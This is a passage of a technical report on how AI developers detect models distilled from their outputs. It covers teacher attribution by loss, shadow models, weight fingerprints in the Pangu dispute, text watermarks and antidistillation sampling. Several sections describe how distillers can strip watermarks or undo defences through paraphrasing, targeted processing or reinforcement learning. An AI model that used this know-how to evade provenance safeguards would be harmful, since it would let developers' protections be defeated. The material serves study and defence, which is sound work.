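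If Moonshot relayed requests to Claude, as Anthropic says, a customer of Moonshot's own service who was told "I'm Claude" may have been talking to Claude rather than to a model distilled from it. An investigator can rule this out by running the downloaded weights. Careful distillers can also remove every mention of Claude from their data with a simple search, so a wrong name is better evidence of careless data cleaning than of distillation.

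Shared phrases are only slightly better evidence of distillation. Rawat and colleagues counted stock phrases and headings in models' answers to 200 maths problems. Llama 3.3 used numbered "Step" headings in all 200. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of its answers, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "I've got this problem" in 17.5%. Many human tutors use Claude's phrase too. A distiller can also prevent such habits by asking the teacher model for a different layout.

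Rawat and colleagues tested whether overall similarity between answers can reveal which teacher a model was trained from. They trained 24 small students from teachers they had chosen, and kept the 19 that improved as a result. Comparing the words and phrases in each student's answers with those of four candidate teachers identified the right teacher for only 9 of the 19.

### Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint

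The method that Rawat and colleagues recommend measures how a model has changed. The investigator needs the suspect model, an earlier checkpoint of the same family and a list of possible teachers. He gives every candidate teacher the same public prompts and collects the answers. He then measures how well the suspect and the earlier checkpoint each predict those answers. The score for a teacher is

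$$f = \ell_R - \ell_S$$

where $\ell_S$ is the suspect's loss on the teacher's text and $\ell_R$ is the earlier checkpoint's loss on the same text. Each loss is averaged over the tokens, and a lower one means a better prediction. A high score means that something in the later training made this teacher's writing much easier to predict.

With two candidate teachers, the losses might be:

| | Teacher A's text | Teacher B's text |
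|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint's loss | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Suspect's loss | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Score | 0.30 | 0.05 |

A is the likelier teacher because the suspect's predictions improved most on A's text, where the probability of a typical token rose from about 33% to 45%. The suspect still predicts B's text better, with a loss of 0.55 against 0.80 for A's, but B's text was easy to predict all along, perhaps because its answers are short and plain. An investigator who looked only at the suspect would miss this and accuse B.

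The correction makes a large difference. This table shows how many of the 19 students each method matched to the right teacher:

| What the method compares | Llama's students | Qwen's students | GPT-OSS's students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and phrases | 7 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Meaning of the answers | 7 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Suspect's loss alone | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Suspect's loss and the earlier checkpoint's | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

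Identifying the teacher from the suspect model's loss alone was less accurate than random guessing, which would be right a quarter of the time. For the students of Qwen and GPT-OSS, some other teacher's text was always easier to predict than their own teacher's.

The investigator doesn't need to know which questions the distiller asked. The students had learned from answers to maths and reasoning problems, but the method still identified the teacher of all 19 when the researchers tested them with programming prompts. It also correctly picked R1 out of ten candidates for each of seven models that other people had trained. DeepSeek had distilled six of them from R1, and researchers had trained the seventh, s1.1-32B, using R1's outputs.

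The signal appears very early in training. Rawat and colleagues saved a copy of one student model after every 16 training examples and found that 32 examples were enough to identify each of the three teachers. Because the method is so sensitive, a positive result doesn't show how much a lab distilled. A lab that trained on a few dozen of Claude's answers could test positive, as could one that trained on millions, but only the second could have gained much from it.

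One of the paper's six authors works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research. However, the code is public, and some of the results are awkward for OpenAI.

### When the real teacher may not be on the list

All of these results come from tests in which the real teacher was among the candidates. In an actual investigation it may not be, and the method will still rank one candidate first. Rawat and colleagues therefore look at the margin, the gap between the best score and the second best, which is 0.25 in the invented example. They report distillation only if the same teacher ranks first on two separate sets of prompts and the margin is clearly above a threshold on both.

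Choosing the threshold is the hard part. The researchers tested each model twice, once with its real teacher among the candidates and once without it, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Models used to set the threshold | Models tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The 19 controlled students | The same 19 | 85.5% |
| Controlled students built on other base models | Students built on the base model left out | 82.9% |
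| Controlled students of two teachers | Students of the third teacher | 60.5% |
| The 19 controlled students | The seven outside models | 53.6% |
| Six of the outside models | The seventh | 92.9% |

The threshold works on new students if the investigator has already seen other students of the same teacher. With an unfamiliar teacher, accuracy falls to 60.5%, not much better than chance. For example, when GPT-OSS was left out of both the calibration and the list of candidate teachers, the test wrongly named another teacher for four of GPT-OSS's six students.

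The test also misses real cases. It ranked R1 first for s1.1-32B on both sets of prompts. The margin was very large on one set, but on the other it was 0.105, below the threshold of 0.176, so the test did not report distillation. The threshold came from the six models that DeepSeek itself distilled from R1, presumably using much more of R1's text than s1.1-32B was trained on. A lower threshold would have detected the distillation in s1.1-32B but probably produced more false positives for other models.

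To test a Chinese model for signs of Claude, an investigator would therefore want some models that definitely learned from Claude and some that definitely did not. Anthropic could make both by fine-tuning small open models. It has probably already trained some models on Claude's outputs, since it has described gains from distillation in its own research. An outsider would have to break Anthropic's terms or get its permission to do the same.

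The choice of earlier checkpoint also matters. Rawat and colleagues call the method reasonably robust to this choice, but their results include an exception, in which they distilled GPT-OSS into a Llama model that already followed instructions. They identified GPT-OSS every time when they compared the student with the model it started from, but never when they compared it with the plain base version of the same Llama model. Fine-tuning a base model to follow instructions changes its writing a great deal, which can obscure the teacher's influence.

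A distiller could also try to disguise the text. When the researchers asked Llama to write its solutions in an unusual format, the method identified the teacher of only two of the four students, down from all four. It identified three when they first showed each candidate teacher some of the student's answers, so that it would write in a similar format. They did not test having one model rewrite another's answers before training. The method might then identify the original teacher, the rewriter or neither.

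### Hidden reasoning

The most serious limitation is that the test may not work without reasoning traces. When Rawat and colleagues gave it only R1's final answers, it failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven outside models. On one set of prompts, R1's responses averaged about 5,100 words, of which only 284 were the final answer, so the missing text was most of what the students had learned to imitate. A student that has learned to write thousands of words of reasoning first may also assign a low probability to a bare answer.

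Unlike R1, Claude and OpenAI's models don't show their full reasoning. Outsiders testing Kimi K3 for signs of Claude would have to use Claude's answers and the summaries of its reasoning. The test failed on R1 when it used that kind of text, so they could conclude almost nothing from a low score for Claude.

Anthropic and OpenAI are in a much better position because they have their own models' full traces and Moonshot has published K3's weights. Anthropic also has records of the replies it sent to the accounts it links to Moonshot. If Moonshot's operators got Claude to write out its reasoning and then trained on the result, those replies are the best text to test. Anthropic would still need a suitable earlier checkpoint, which could be difficult to find because Moonshot says it changed the architecture for K3.

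### What the test suggests about QwQ, R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on three models or model families whose teachers are known only to their developers. They describe these results as preliminary because real models may have had several teachers at different stages of training, and the candidate teachers may have learned from one another.

Their clearest result concerns Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Alibaba released a preview in November 2024 and the finished model in March 2025. DeepSeek released R1 between the two, in January. From the preview to the finished model, QwQ-32B improved much more at predicting R1's text than at predicting any other candidate's. The preview is a good earlier checkpoint for comparison and the dates fit, so Alibaba may well have used R1's outputs. R1's licence allows this, so it would not have been unauthorised distillation.

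The result for R1 itself is weaker. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ preview both scored near the top, which fits OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek but doesn't separate o1 from QwQ as the possible source. The researchers also had to use DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller model, as the earlier checkpoint, so the scores reflect everything DeepSeek changed between that model and R1, including the web pages in its later training data.

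For OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, the top candidates were two Chinese models, R1 and the QwQ preview. Taken at face value, this would mean that OpenAI had distilled a Chinese rival. The researchers suggest that R1, QwQ and GPT-OSS may instead all have acquired patterns from o1, which the test would probably miss because OpenAI hides o1's reasoning. They also had no good earlier checkpoint for GPT-OSS, so they used GPT-2 XL, a far older OpenAI model. They call the conclusion "highly uncertain". Treating the R1 result as proof against DeepSeek would require a reason not to treat the GPT-OSS result as proof against OpenAI.

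### The unusual characters in o1's writing

OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use an unusual number of characters outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 letters, digits and symbols. Rawat and colleagues looked for students that had learned to do the same. They saved each of o1's answers in two versions, one with the original characters and one with each non-ASCII character replaced by a code, so that a bullet point became `\u2022`. For each version, they subtracted the earlier checkpoint's loss from the student's loss, then measured how much higher the result was for the version with codes. A positive gap means that, since the earlier checkpoint, the student has improved more at predicting the original text than the text with codes.

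| Models | Gap |
|---|---|
| Four students trained on o1's outputs | +0.057 to +0.073 |
| Google's Gemma 3 12B | +0.037 |
| Two versions of Gemma 3 27B | +0.007 each |
| Four Llama models | −0.008 to +0.001 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base version | +0.002 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned version | −0.073 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.32 or +0.83, depending on the earlier checkpoint |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.94 |

All four students tested positive, but so did the three Gemma 3 models, which the researchers had no reason to think Google had distilled from o1. The students' gaps were larger, so a higher cutoff would separate the two groups in this sample. That cutoff may not work on other models, because Gemma 2's gap was as large as any of the students', though in the opposite direction, and o1 presumably didn't cause it. Ordinary changes between two generations of a model can evidently shift this measure as much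 as distillation does.

R1's gap is about 13 times the largest gap among the students trained directly on o1's outputs. DeepSeek could hardly have trained R1 more directly on o1's text than that, so a poorly matched earlier checkpoint probably explains part of the gap. GPT-OSS-120B's gap fell from 0.83 to 0.32 when the researchers replaced GPT-2 XL with a more similar model as the earlier checkpoint. Rawat and colleagues treat the characters as a cue that needs other evidence, which seems right.

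### Training models for comparison

An investigator with more time and computing power can train some models on the teacher's outputs and others without them, then see how the two groups differ. Chen and Du (2026) call these "shadow models" in *Poster*, a short conference paper. They started with 500 questions and two openly available models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B as the base for every student. They fine-tuned 50 copies of the Llama model on the teacher's reasoning and another 50 on reference answers that did not come from the teacher.

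For each question, they recorded how well the two groups predicted the teacher's reasoning. A suspect then gets a log-likelihood ratio for each question. The ratio is positive if the suspect's prediction looks more like the distilled group's and negative if it looks more like the independent group's. The suspect's score, $\Lambda$, is the sum of these ratios.

A single question is weak evidence because the two groups overlap heavily. Adding up the results from many questions makes the difference much clearer. If each of 500 independent questions favoured distillation by odds of only 1.02 to 1, the combined odds would be about 20,000 to 1. In the experiment, the totals for the two groups did not overlap.

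The last step turns the score into a p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{M + 1}$$

$M$ is the number of independent shadow models, and $k$ is how many of them scored at least as high as the suspect. With 50 shadow models and none scoring as high, $p$ is 1/51, or about 0.02. If two had scored as high, it would be 3/51, or about 0.06. $p$ is roughly how often an independently trained model would look at least as suspicious as the suspect. It is not the probability that the suspect is innocent, which also depends on the strength of the other evidence.

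With 50 shadow models, the formula also can't give a p-value below about 0.02, however obvious the distillation. An investigator who tested 100 innocent models at that level could expect to accuse about two of them. A p-value of 0.001 would take at least 999 independent shadow models.

Chen and Du's test correctly identified every suspect model as distilled or independent. When they trained suspects on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning, the scores fell, especially if a different company's model did the paraphrasing, but the test still flagged all of these suspects. Training a new set of shadow models on paraphrased text made the separation between distilled and independent models clear again.

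These are good results from a very easy case. The suspect models had the same base model and training as the shadow models, and the investigator knew which questions the distiller had used. Anthropic might know some of the questions from its logs, but it would not know the rest of Moonshot's training recipe, and fine-tuning a hundred copies of a model with 2.8 trillion weights would be extremely expensive.

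The independent shadow models are also an imperfect stand-in for an innocent lab's model, because they learned from reference answers alone. A lab that never distilled Claude would probably still train on reasoning traces from its own models or from an open one such as R1, and the resulting model could look more like Claude's student than one trained only on reference answers would. An investigator could deal with this by training some of the independent group on other teachers' reasoning, which would in effect combine the shadow models with the line-up that Rawat and colleagues used.

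### A comparison with Claude's and GPT's reasoning

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026) found that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 predicted reasoning text from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol much better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash or the American model Inkling did. This is more relevant to the current accusations than the tests above because it concerns recent models from two of the accused labs and the kind of text that American developers hide.

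The researchers call their findings "suggestive but inconclusive". The Stack's *Stolen valor* quotes one of them, Joachim Schaeffer, as saying "there's no proof", although what they saw was consistent with distillation. They tested 90 questions, according to Thairath Online's *Researchers Penetrate AI Thought Processes* (2026), which adds that Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

Model size could also explain the result, a problem that comparison with an earlier checkpoint is meant to correct. Larger models usually predict any text better, and K3 is one of the largest open models. An investigator could check this by testing whether K3 and GLM-5.2 have an equally large advantage on text from people or unrelated models. If the advantage were limited to text from Claude and GPT, the case for distillation would be considerably stronger.

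### Copied weights and the Pangu dispute

All of these tests look for copied outputs. A lab can also start from another developer's weights and train them further, which leaves different evidence. For example, DeepSeek made one of its smaller R1 models by fine-tuning the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's answers. A test for copied weights should link that model to Qwen, and a test for copied outputs should link it to R1.

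Comparing a model's weights with Claude's would probably not show whether it was distilled from Claude, because a distilled model has its own weights. Anthropic also keeps Claude's weights secret, and nobody has accused Moonshot of having them.

The best-known dispute over copied weights concerns two families of Chinese models. Huawei published the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measured how widely the weights vary within each layer's attention matrices, the tables of weights used to compute attention. This gives one number per layer for each of four kinds of matrix. The paper then calculated how closely the pattern of these numbers across one model's layers matches the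 pattern in another model.

If the spread of the weights in four successive layers is 0.020, 0.024, 0.022 and 0.030 in one model and exactly twice that in another, the correlation is 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Multiplying all the weights by a constant therefore doesn't hide the connection between the models.

Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the 12 models in the paper's wider comparison fell between 0.3 and 0.7. In models with known origins, the patterns barely changed when Nvidia fine-tuned a Llama model, and they remained similar when Alibaba turned a small Qwen model into a mixture of experts, the kind of design Kimi K3 uses. Yoon and colleagues accuse Huawei of converting Qwen2.5-14B in the same way.

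A correlation of 0.927 is a good reason for suspicion, but not proof. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so 0.927 is not far above what two related models can produce. A sample of 12 models is also too small to show how often unrelated ones reach that value. The test has detected real connections in known cases, but it is harder to show that it rarely finds false ones.

Huawei's code also contained some evidence. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for TMTPost, reports that it still included the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". That shows Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, which is a much smaller matter than using its weights. Open-source licences often require users to keep such notices. Huawei said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against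 Pangu LLM*.

Huawei denied the main charge the day after the paper appeared, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). It also said that it had made important innovations in the model's architecture and that Pangu was the first large model built entirely on its own Ascend chips. Neither claim rules out copying, because a lab can start with someone else's weights, then change the architecture and train on its own chips.

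The accusers were more open about their method than about themselves. zhangxinyue describes the author as an unnamed person who claims to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, but the paper lists six names. Who they are matters less here than in the disputes over Claude, because both models' weights are public and anyone can repeat the calculation.

Newer tests measure how the weights behave as well as how widely they vary. *AttnDiff* (2026) changes one word in a prompt so that the word contradicts the rest of the prompt, then measures how the model's attention shifts. In a pilot study, models derived from Llama-2-7B shifted in similar ways, while Qwen2.5-7B behaved differently. Distinguishing those models is easier than deciding whether a close match between Pangu and Qwen could have arisen by chance.

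Huawei could give better evidence of how Pangu was made than any outside test by releasing checkpoints from the beginning of its training. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so any resemblance to Qwen should be absent from the first checkpoint and appear only later. If Huawei had started from Qwen's weights, the resemblance would be strongest at the beginning.

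## Marking or altering a model's outputs so that copying shows

Rawat and colleagues had to infer a teacher's influence from unmarked text. A developer can instead hide a pattern in its model's answers before anyone collects them. If a student model later shows the same pattern, that is much stronger evidence of copying than a similar style. The developer can also alter the answers so that a student learns less from them. Anthropic and Google already mark their models' text, but their stated aim is to help people recognise AI-written material, not to detect distillation.

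### How a text watermark works

A model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, and a watermark hides a signal in those choices. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, describe the scheme that most later work builds on:

1. Before the model picks a token, the software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to get a number that looks random.
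2. The number splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same key and the same preceding tokens always give the same split.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, and the model then picks a token as usual.
4. To check a text later, the developer uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts the green tokens.

Suppose the text so far is "For lunch she ordered a bowl of", and the model gives soup a probability of 50%, pasta 40%, rice 9% and gravel 1%. If soup and gravel are green and the bonus is 1, soup rises to 72%. After other words, pasta may be green and soup red, so the bonus doesn't always favor soup.

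The count gives a z-score, which measures how far the number of green tokens is above what chance would produce:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

$G$ is the number of green tokens, $T$ is the length of the text in tokens and $\gamma$ is the fraction of the vocabulary that is green. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. A text with 130 has a z-score of 30/7.07, or 4.2, which about one unmarked text in 90,000 would reach. The same proportion in a text of 20 tokens (13 green) gives a z-score of only 1.3, which about one in 11 would reach.

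The bonus has very little effect when only one word is right. If the correct token has a probability of 99% and is red, the bonus raises the probability of the green alternatives from 1% to 2.7%. Code and exact facts therefore carry a weaker mark than ordinary prose.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and uses a key to choose one through a knockout tournament. Averaged over all possible keys, each token keeps its original probability, so the method should not lower the quality of the text.

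### Why a student inherits the mark

In SFT, a student raises the probability of each token the teacher wrote. If the teacher picked green tokens unusually often after certain words, the student learns a slight preference for the same tokens after the same words. The student doesn't need the watermark key to learn this, and its developer may never notice. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), borrowing the term "radioactive" from earlier work on images.

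The inherited preference is faint because it appears only after word sequences that were in the marked training text. Suppose 51% of a student's tokens are green, when chance would give 50%. Over 200 tokens, that gives a z-score of 0.28, which is indistinguishable from chance, but over a million tokens it gives 20, which chance would almost never produce. However, the investigator has to count each combination of words only once. When Sander and colleagues left repeats in, their test falsely flagged text from a model that had not been trained on marked text, with an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰.

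Someone who has the student's weights can feed the student the teacher's marked text and check, at each point, how much probability it assigns to a green token coming next. The student doesn't have to generate any text, and the test focuses on the word sequences where a trace is most likely.

Sander and colleagues had one Llama model write 100,000 instructions and answers, then trained an older Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. The table shows how much of the training text had to be marked for the p-value to fall below 0.00001.

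| Access to the suspect | Developer kept the outputs used in training | Developer did not keep them |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% | 5% |
| Text only | 1% | About 10% |

The developer doesn't need to know exactly which outputs the student was trained on. When 5% of the training text was marked and investigators had the student's weights, they got p-values below 10⁻³⁰ even when the student had used only a tenth of the outputs on file. So Anthropic could test a model against every reply it sent to a group of suspicious accounts, even if the lab threw most of those replies away.

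### What weakens the trace

A developer can accidentally weaken the inherited trace when it designs the watermark. If the lists depend on more of the preceding tokens, each sequence of those tokens appears less often in training, and the student learns less about it. Pan and colleagues tested samples of a million tokens of a student's writing. The green-list mark was obvious when the lists depended on one preceding token, still clear with two, and undetectable with three. SynthID-Text's mark was already undetectable with two. Sander and colleagues note that the lists need to depend on enough preceding tokens to avoid biases in the text, so the setting that is best for text quality may make distillation harder to detect.

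A lab can also remove the trace deliberately. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, ordinary paraphrasing of the teacher's text before training weakened the trace but didn't always eliminate it. Processing aimed at the particular watermark removed the trace in every setting they tried, and one version did so without noticeably lowering the student's benchmark scores. The lead author was an intern at Zhipu, another author worked there, and the teacher was one of Zhipu's GLM models, so at least one of the accused labs probably knows this research well. The accusers can learn from it too, because the team published its code and presented the results as a warning to developers.

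Further training has less effect. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a marked student again on human-written text, and the typical p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. That is much weaker evidence, but it would still convince most people. Pan and colleagues add that marks can collide when a student learns from several watermarked teachers. This could matter if the accused labs distilled several American models, as the US agencies say.

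### Choosing the words a student will learn from

The ordinary watermark gives "gravel" the same bonus as "soup", which risks spoiling the sentence for little gain. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, instead choose the words that should leave the strongest trace after training. They can't know what model a distiller will train, so they use a small open model as a stand-in student. The adjustment to each token's score is proportional to

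$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(g_t - L)$$

where $q_t$ is the stand-in's probability for the token, $g_t$ is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red, and $L$ is the total probability of all the green tokens. The formula approximates how much training on that token would raise the student's preference for green ones. Likely tokens get large adjustments and unlikely ones are left almost alone.

In the lunch example, $L$ is 0.51 if the stand-in has the same probabilities as the teacher. Soup gets an adjustment of 0.50 × 0.49 = +0.245, pasta gets −0.204 and gravel gets only +0.005. The next table multiplies these adjustments by 2.4 so that the two methods raise the total probability of green words by about the same amount, from 51% to 74%.

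| Word | List | No watermark | Ordinary watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | Green | 50% | 72.4% | 72.8% |
| pasta | Red | 40% | 21.3% | 19.8% |
| rice | Red | 9% | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| gravel | Green | 1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The fingerprint gives almost the same signal and makes the absurd word less likely than before.

To test a suspect model, the developer measures $g$, the average probability that the model picks a green token, over $n$ different contexts. A conservative p-value is $\exp(-2n(g-\gamma)^2)$. With 10,000 contexts, half the vocabulary green ($\gamma = 0.5$) and $g = 0.52$, the p-value is about 0.0003. The developer can compute the probabilities from the model's weights or estimate them by sampling text, which takes more queries.

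Xu and colleagues compared the two methods in three areas:

- **Mathematics:** They used 7,473 school problems. When they set both methods so that the teacher was equally accurate, the fingerprint gave a p-value of 0.01 and the ordinary watermark 0.09.
- **Dialogue:** With 8,192 prompts from open-ended conversations, the fingerprint again gave stronger evidence for the same loss of quality. They measured quality by how natural the text looked to the unmarked teacher.
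- **Code:** They trained students on answers to 674 programming tasks and found the same advantage, this time judging quality by whether the teacher's programs passed their tests.

The advantage also held when the student was a Llama model and the stand-in was a Qwen model, which matters because a developer won't know in advance which model the student will be. But a p-value of 0.01 is still fairly weak grounds for an accusation, and a stronger fingerprint makes the teacher less accurate. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues used a setting at which the teacher solved only 52% of the school problems. No developer would want to sell a model weakened that much to all its customers. Xu and colleagues expect developers to fingerprint only the answers to requests that look like distillation, but then part of a student's training data may be unmarked, which weakens the evidence.

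### Comparing the real key with decoys

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a test at Meta for suspects whose weights are private. They found that training on marked text changes a student's weights in two ways. Most of the change comes from learning the task, but a much smaller part depends on the watermark key. Their test looks for signs of that smaller part in the student's writing:

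1. The developer has the teacher answer 512 prompts under the real key, then again under each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used with customers.
2. It runs each set of answers, and the suspect's own answers to other prompts, through a small clean model. For each set it calculates how that model's weights would have to change to make the answers more likely.
3. It removes the kinds of change that answers from 43 unmarked models also produce, since these reflect the subject and format.
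4. It ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely what is left matches the suspect.

The p-value comes from the formula Chen and Du used, with decoy keys in place of shadow models, so it is 0.001 if no decoy matches as well as the real key. Each decoy key requires only a batch of text, while Chen and Du had to train a new model for each comparison.

Chang and colleagues tried this by training 1,200 students for each of three window lengths, 50 from each of 24 architectures. The students had between 135 million and 8.2 billion weights. The baseline was the text-only version of Sander and colleagues' test. Sander and Fernandez also worked on the new paper, so they had no obvious reason to make the baseline look bad. The table gives the share of students each test caught at a false-alarm threshold of 0.1%.

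| Watermark window | Watermark Basins | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 79% | 29% |
| Two tokens | 66% | 12% |
| Three tokens | 45% | 1.3% |

The test mostly missed students that had learned almost no mathematics. With the three-token window, it caught 92% of the students built on Qwen3-8B-Instruct but only 4% of those built on a small Gemma model, which solved under 2% of the school problems afterwards. A distiller gains little from an undetected student that performs so poorly. However, the test also caught only 24% of the students built on Qwen3-8B-Base, which solved 87% of the problems.

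Other limits are more serious for a real investigation. With the three-token window, the test did no better than chance if 10% or less of the teacher's reasoning traces carried the mark. It also found almost nothing when the investigators tested maths-trained student models with questions about code or ordinary conversation, so an investigator has to guess which subject the lab was collecting data on.

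Later training can also hide the signal. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test still caught at least 93% of the students after a round of RL, but only 1% after more SFT on general reasoning. The signal was still in the weights. The open-weight version of the older test found 95% of the same students when the investigators gave it the original training traces. A lab that publishes its weights is therefore easier to catch. Anthropic keeps records of its replies, so it could run this stronger test on a future Kimi model if Moonshot releases the weights.

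### What each test needs

| Test | What the developer needs | What it needs from the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Sander and colleagues, with weights | Its key and some marked text | The weights |
| Sander and colleagues, without weights | The same | About 10,000 answers |
| Xu and colleagues | Its key, marked text and, when generating it, a stand-in student | The weights, or many sampled words |
| Chang and colleagues | Its key, 999 decoys, fresh teacher text under each, and some clean models | 1,900 answers |

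All of these tests depend on the secret key, so an outsider can't repeat them without the developer's help. The developer could give the key to an independent auditor. The developer should also be able to prove that it chose the key before the suspect model was trained, since anyone who tried enough keys afterwards would eventually find one that seemed to match. Publishing an encrypted copy of the key in advance would be enough to prove this.

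### Which developers mark their text

Google has watermarked text from the Gemini app and website since 2024, and announced the change that May (Axios, *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text*, 2024). Text from the Gemini API carries the watermark too, according to a correction on Google's developer forum under the question *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*

Anthropic announced its own version of SynthID-Text on 14 August 2026 in *How Claude's text watermark works*. By December the watermark covered most current Claude models, including those customers use through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. With some older models, the mark may be unreliable if the customer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. OpenAI uses watermarks for images and says it is working on measures for text.

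Anthropic gives the European Union's AI Act as its reason for marking outputs and doesn't mention distillation. The Act requires developers to mark AI-generated content, and about 190 organisations have signed a code of practice on how to do it, including Google (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). None of these companies is known to use antidistillation fingerprinting.

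Claude's watermark can't settle the accusations made so far. All the exchanges that Anthropic has counted took place before August, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, so the absence of Claude's mark in K3 wouldn't be evidence either way. Google may be better placed to test K3, since the agencies say that Moonshot also distilled Gemini models and K3's weights are public. But the test would work only if Google was already marking the text it sold at the time, and the forum correction doesn't give a starting date.

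Future models may also be difficult to test. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the mark, and most of the traffic it reported in February was aimed at obtaining code. It also says that the key works on "a few words that come before" each choice. If "a few" means three or more, students might inherit very little that a simple token count could detect.

### Making outputs less useful for training

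A watermark lets a distiller learn as much as before. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, tried to make the teacher's reasoning harmful to learn from while keeping its answers useful to customers. They also used a stand-in student. They first worked out which small change to its weights would make it worse at mathematics, then kept two copies, one ordinary and one slightly worse. At each step the teacher picks its next token from

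$$\frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{\log p_T}{\tau} + \lambda\,\frac{\log p_{\text{worse}} - \log p_{\text{ordinary}}}{\epsilon}\right)$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher's probability for a token and $\tau$ is the teacher's temperature. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence, $\epsilon$ is the size of the change that produces the worse copy, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the worse copy gives a token a probability of 22% and the ordinary copy gives it 20%, the token gets a bonus, because training a student on it should move the student towards the worse copy.

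In one comparison by Savani and colleagues, the teacher answered 70% of the questions correctly, but students trained on its reasoning did worse than they would have without distillation. Raising the temperature, which makes the text more random, harmed students as much only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

Accuracy scores alone make the method look better than it is. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that the altered reasoning was often ungrammatical, contained nonsense tokens and got stuck in loops, so both customers and distillers could see that something was wrong. The paper proposes a version that stays coherent. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that a defence has to keep the reasoning fluent and useful, which a count of correct answers doesn't measure.

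Other researchers rewrite the reasoning after the model has produced it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), this cut student models' accuracy on one general-knowledge test to about 10%, roughly what guessing would give. The rewriting in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) is meant to keep everything a human reader needs. The researchers noticed that teacher models' reasoning often contains self-talk that adds little content but is hard for student models to predict.

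These experiments generally stopped after SFT, but a serious lab would go on to RL. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) repeated antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. The altered text held students back at first. After RL, students of the two milder versions almost caught up with a student of the unaltered teacher and did better than a model trained with RL alone. Only the strongest version did lasting damage to students, mainly because the teacher had become so bad. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product.

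The student in that experiment had only half a billion weights, so the result may not carry over to a model as large as Kimi K3. RL undid most of the harm from altered reasoning, but it left the watermark detectable in nearly all of Chang and colleagues' students.

### Secretly giving suspects different answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, so that collecting them is less worthwhile. Most customers would still get unaltered responses. This might also waste more of a distilling lab's money than a ban, because a banned lab knows immediately that it needs new accounts.

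However, many of the suspects could be honest. In the earlier example of a million accounts, about two thirds of the accounts the test flagged belonged to honest customers. A customer who loses an account can complain, but a programmer who gets slightly worse code has no reason to suspect the model's developer and may put the faults into a product. Altered answers would also reach honest people who share a reseller's accounts with a lab, and Moonshot's own customers if it relayed their requests to Claude.

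Customers pay for a model's best attempt, so a developer that secretly gives them something worse is also deceiving them, even if they really are distilling the model. The developer could say in its terms that it may reduce the quality of answers to suspected distillers, without revealing which accounts it suspects. That would be better, although an innocent customer still wouldn't know whether to trust a particular answer. Anthropic has been much more open about its watermark, which it announced and says has no practical effect on quality. A milder option would be to shorten the explanations that suspected distillers receive but keep the answers correct.

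Distillers can also check for tampering, as the agencies say the accused labs already do. A distiller only has to send questions with known answers through several accounts and compare the scores. If an unaltered model gets 80% right and an altered one 72%, a thousand questions on each account would show a gap about four times the usual random variation. Honest customers are unlikely to run such a test, so the distillers whom the change was meant to fool are the most likely to discover it. A watermark that leaves quality unchanged would not show up in the scores.

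## How much of a student model's ability comes from its teacher

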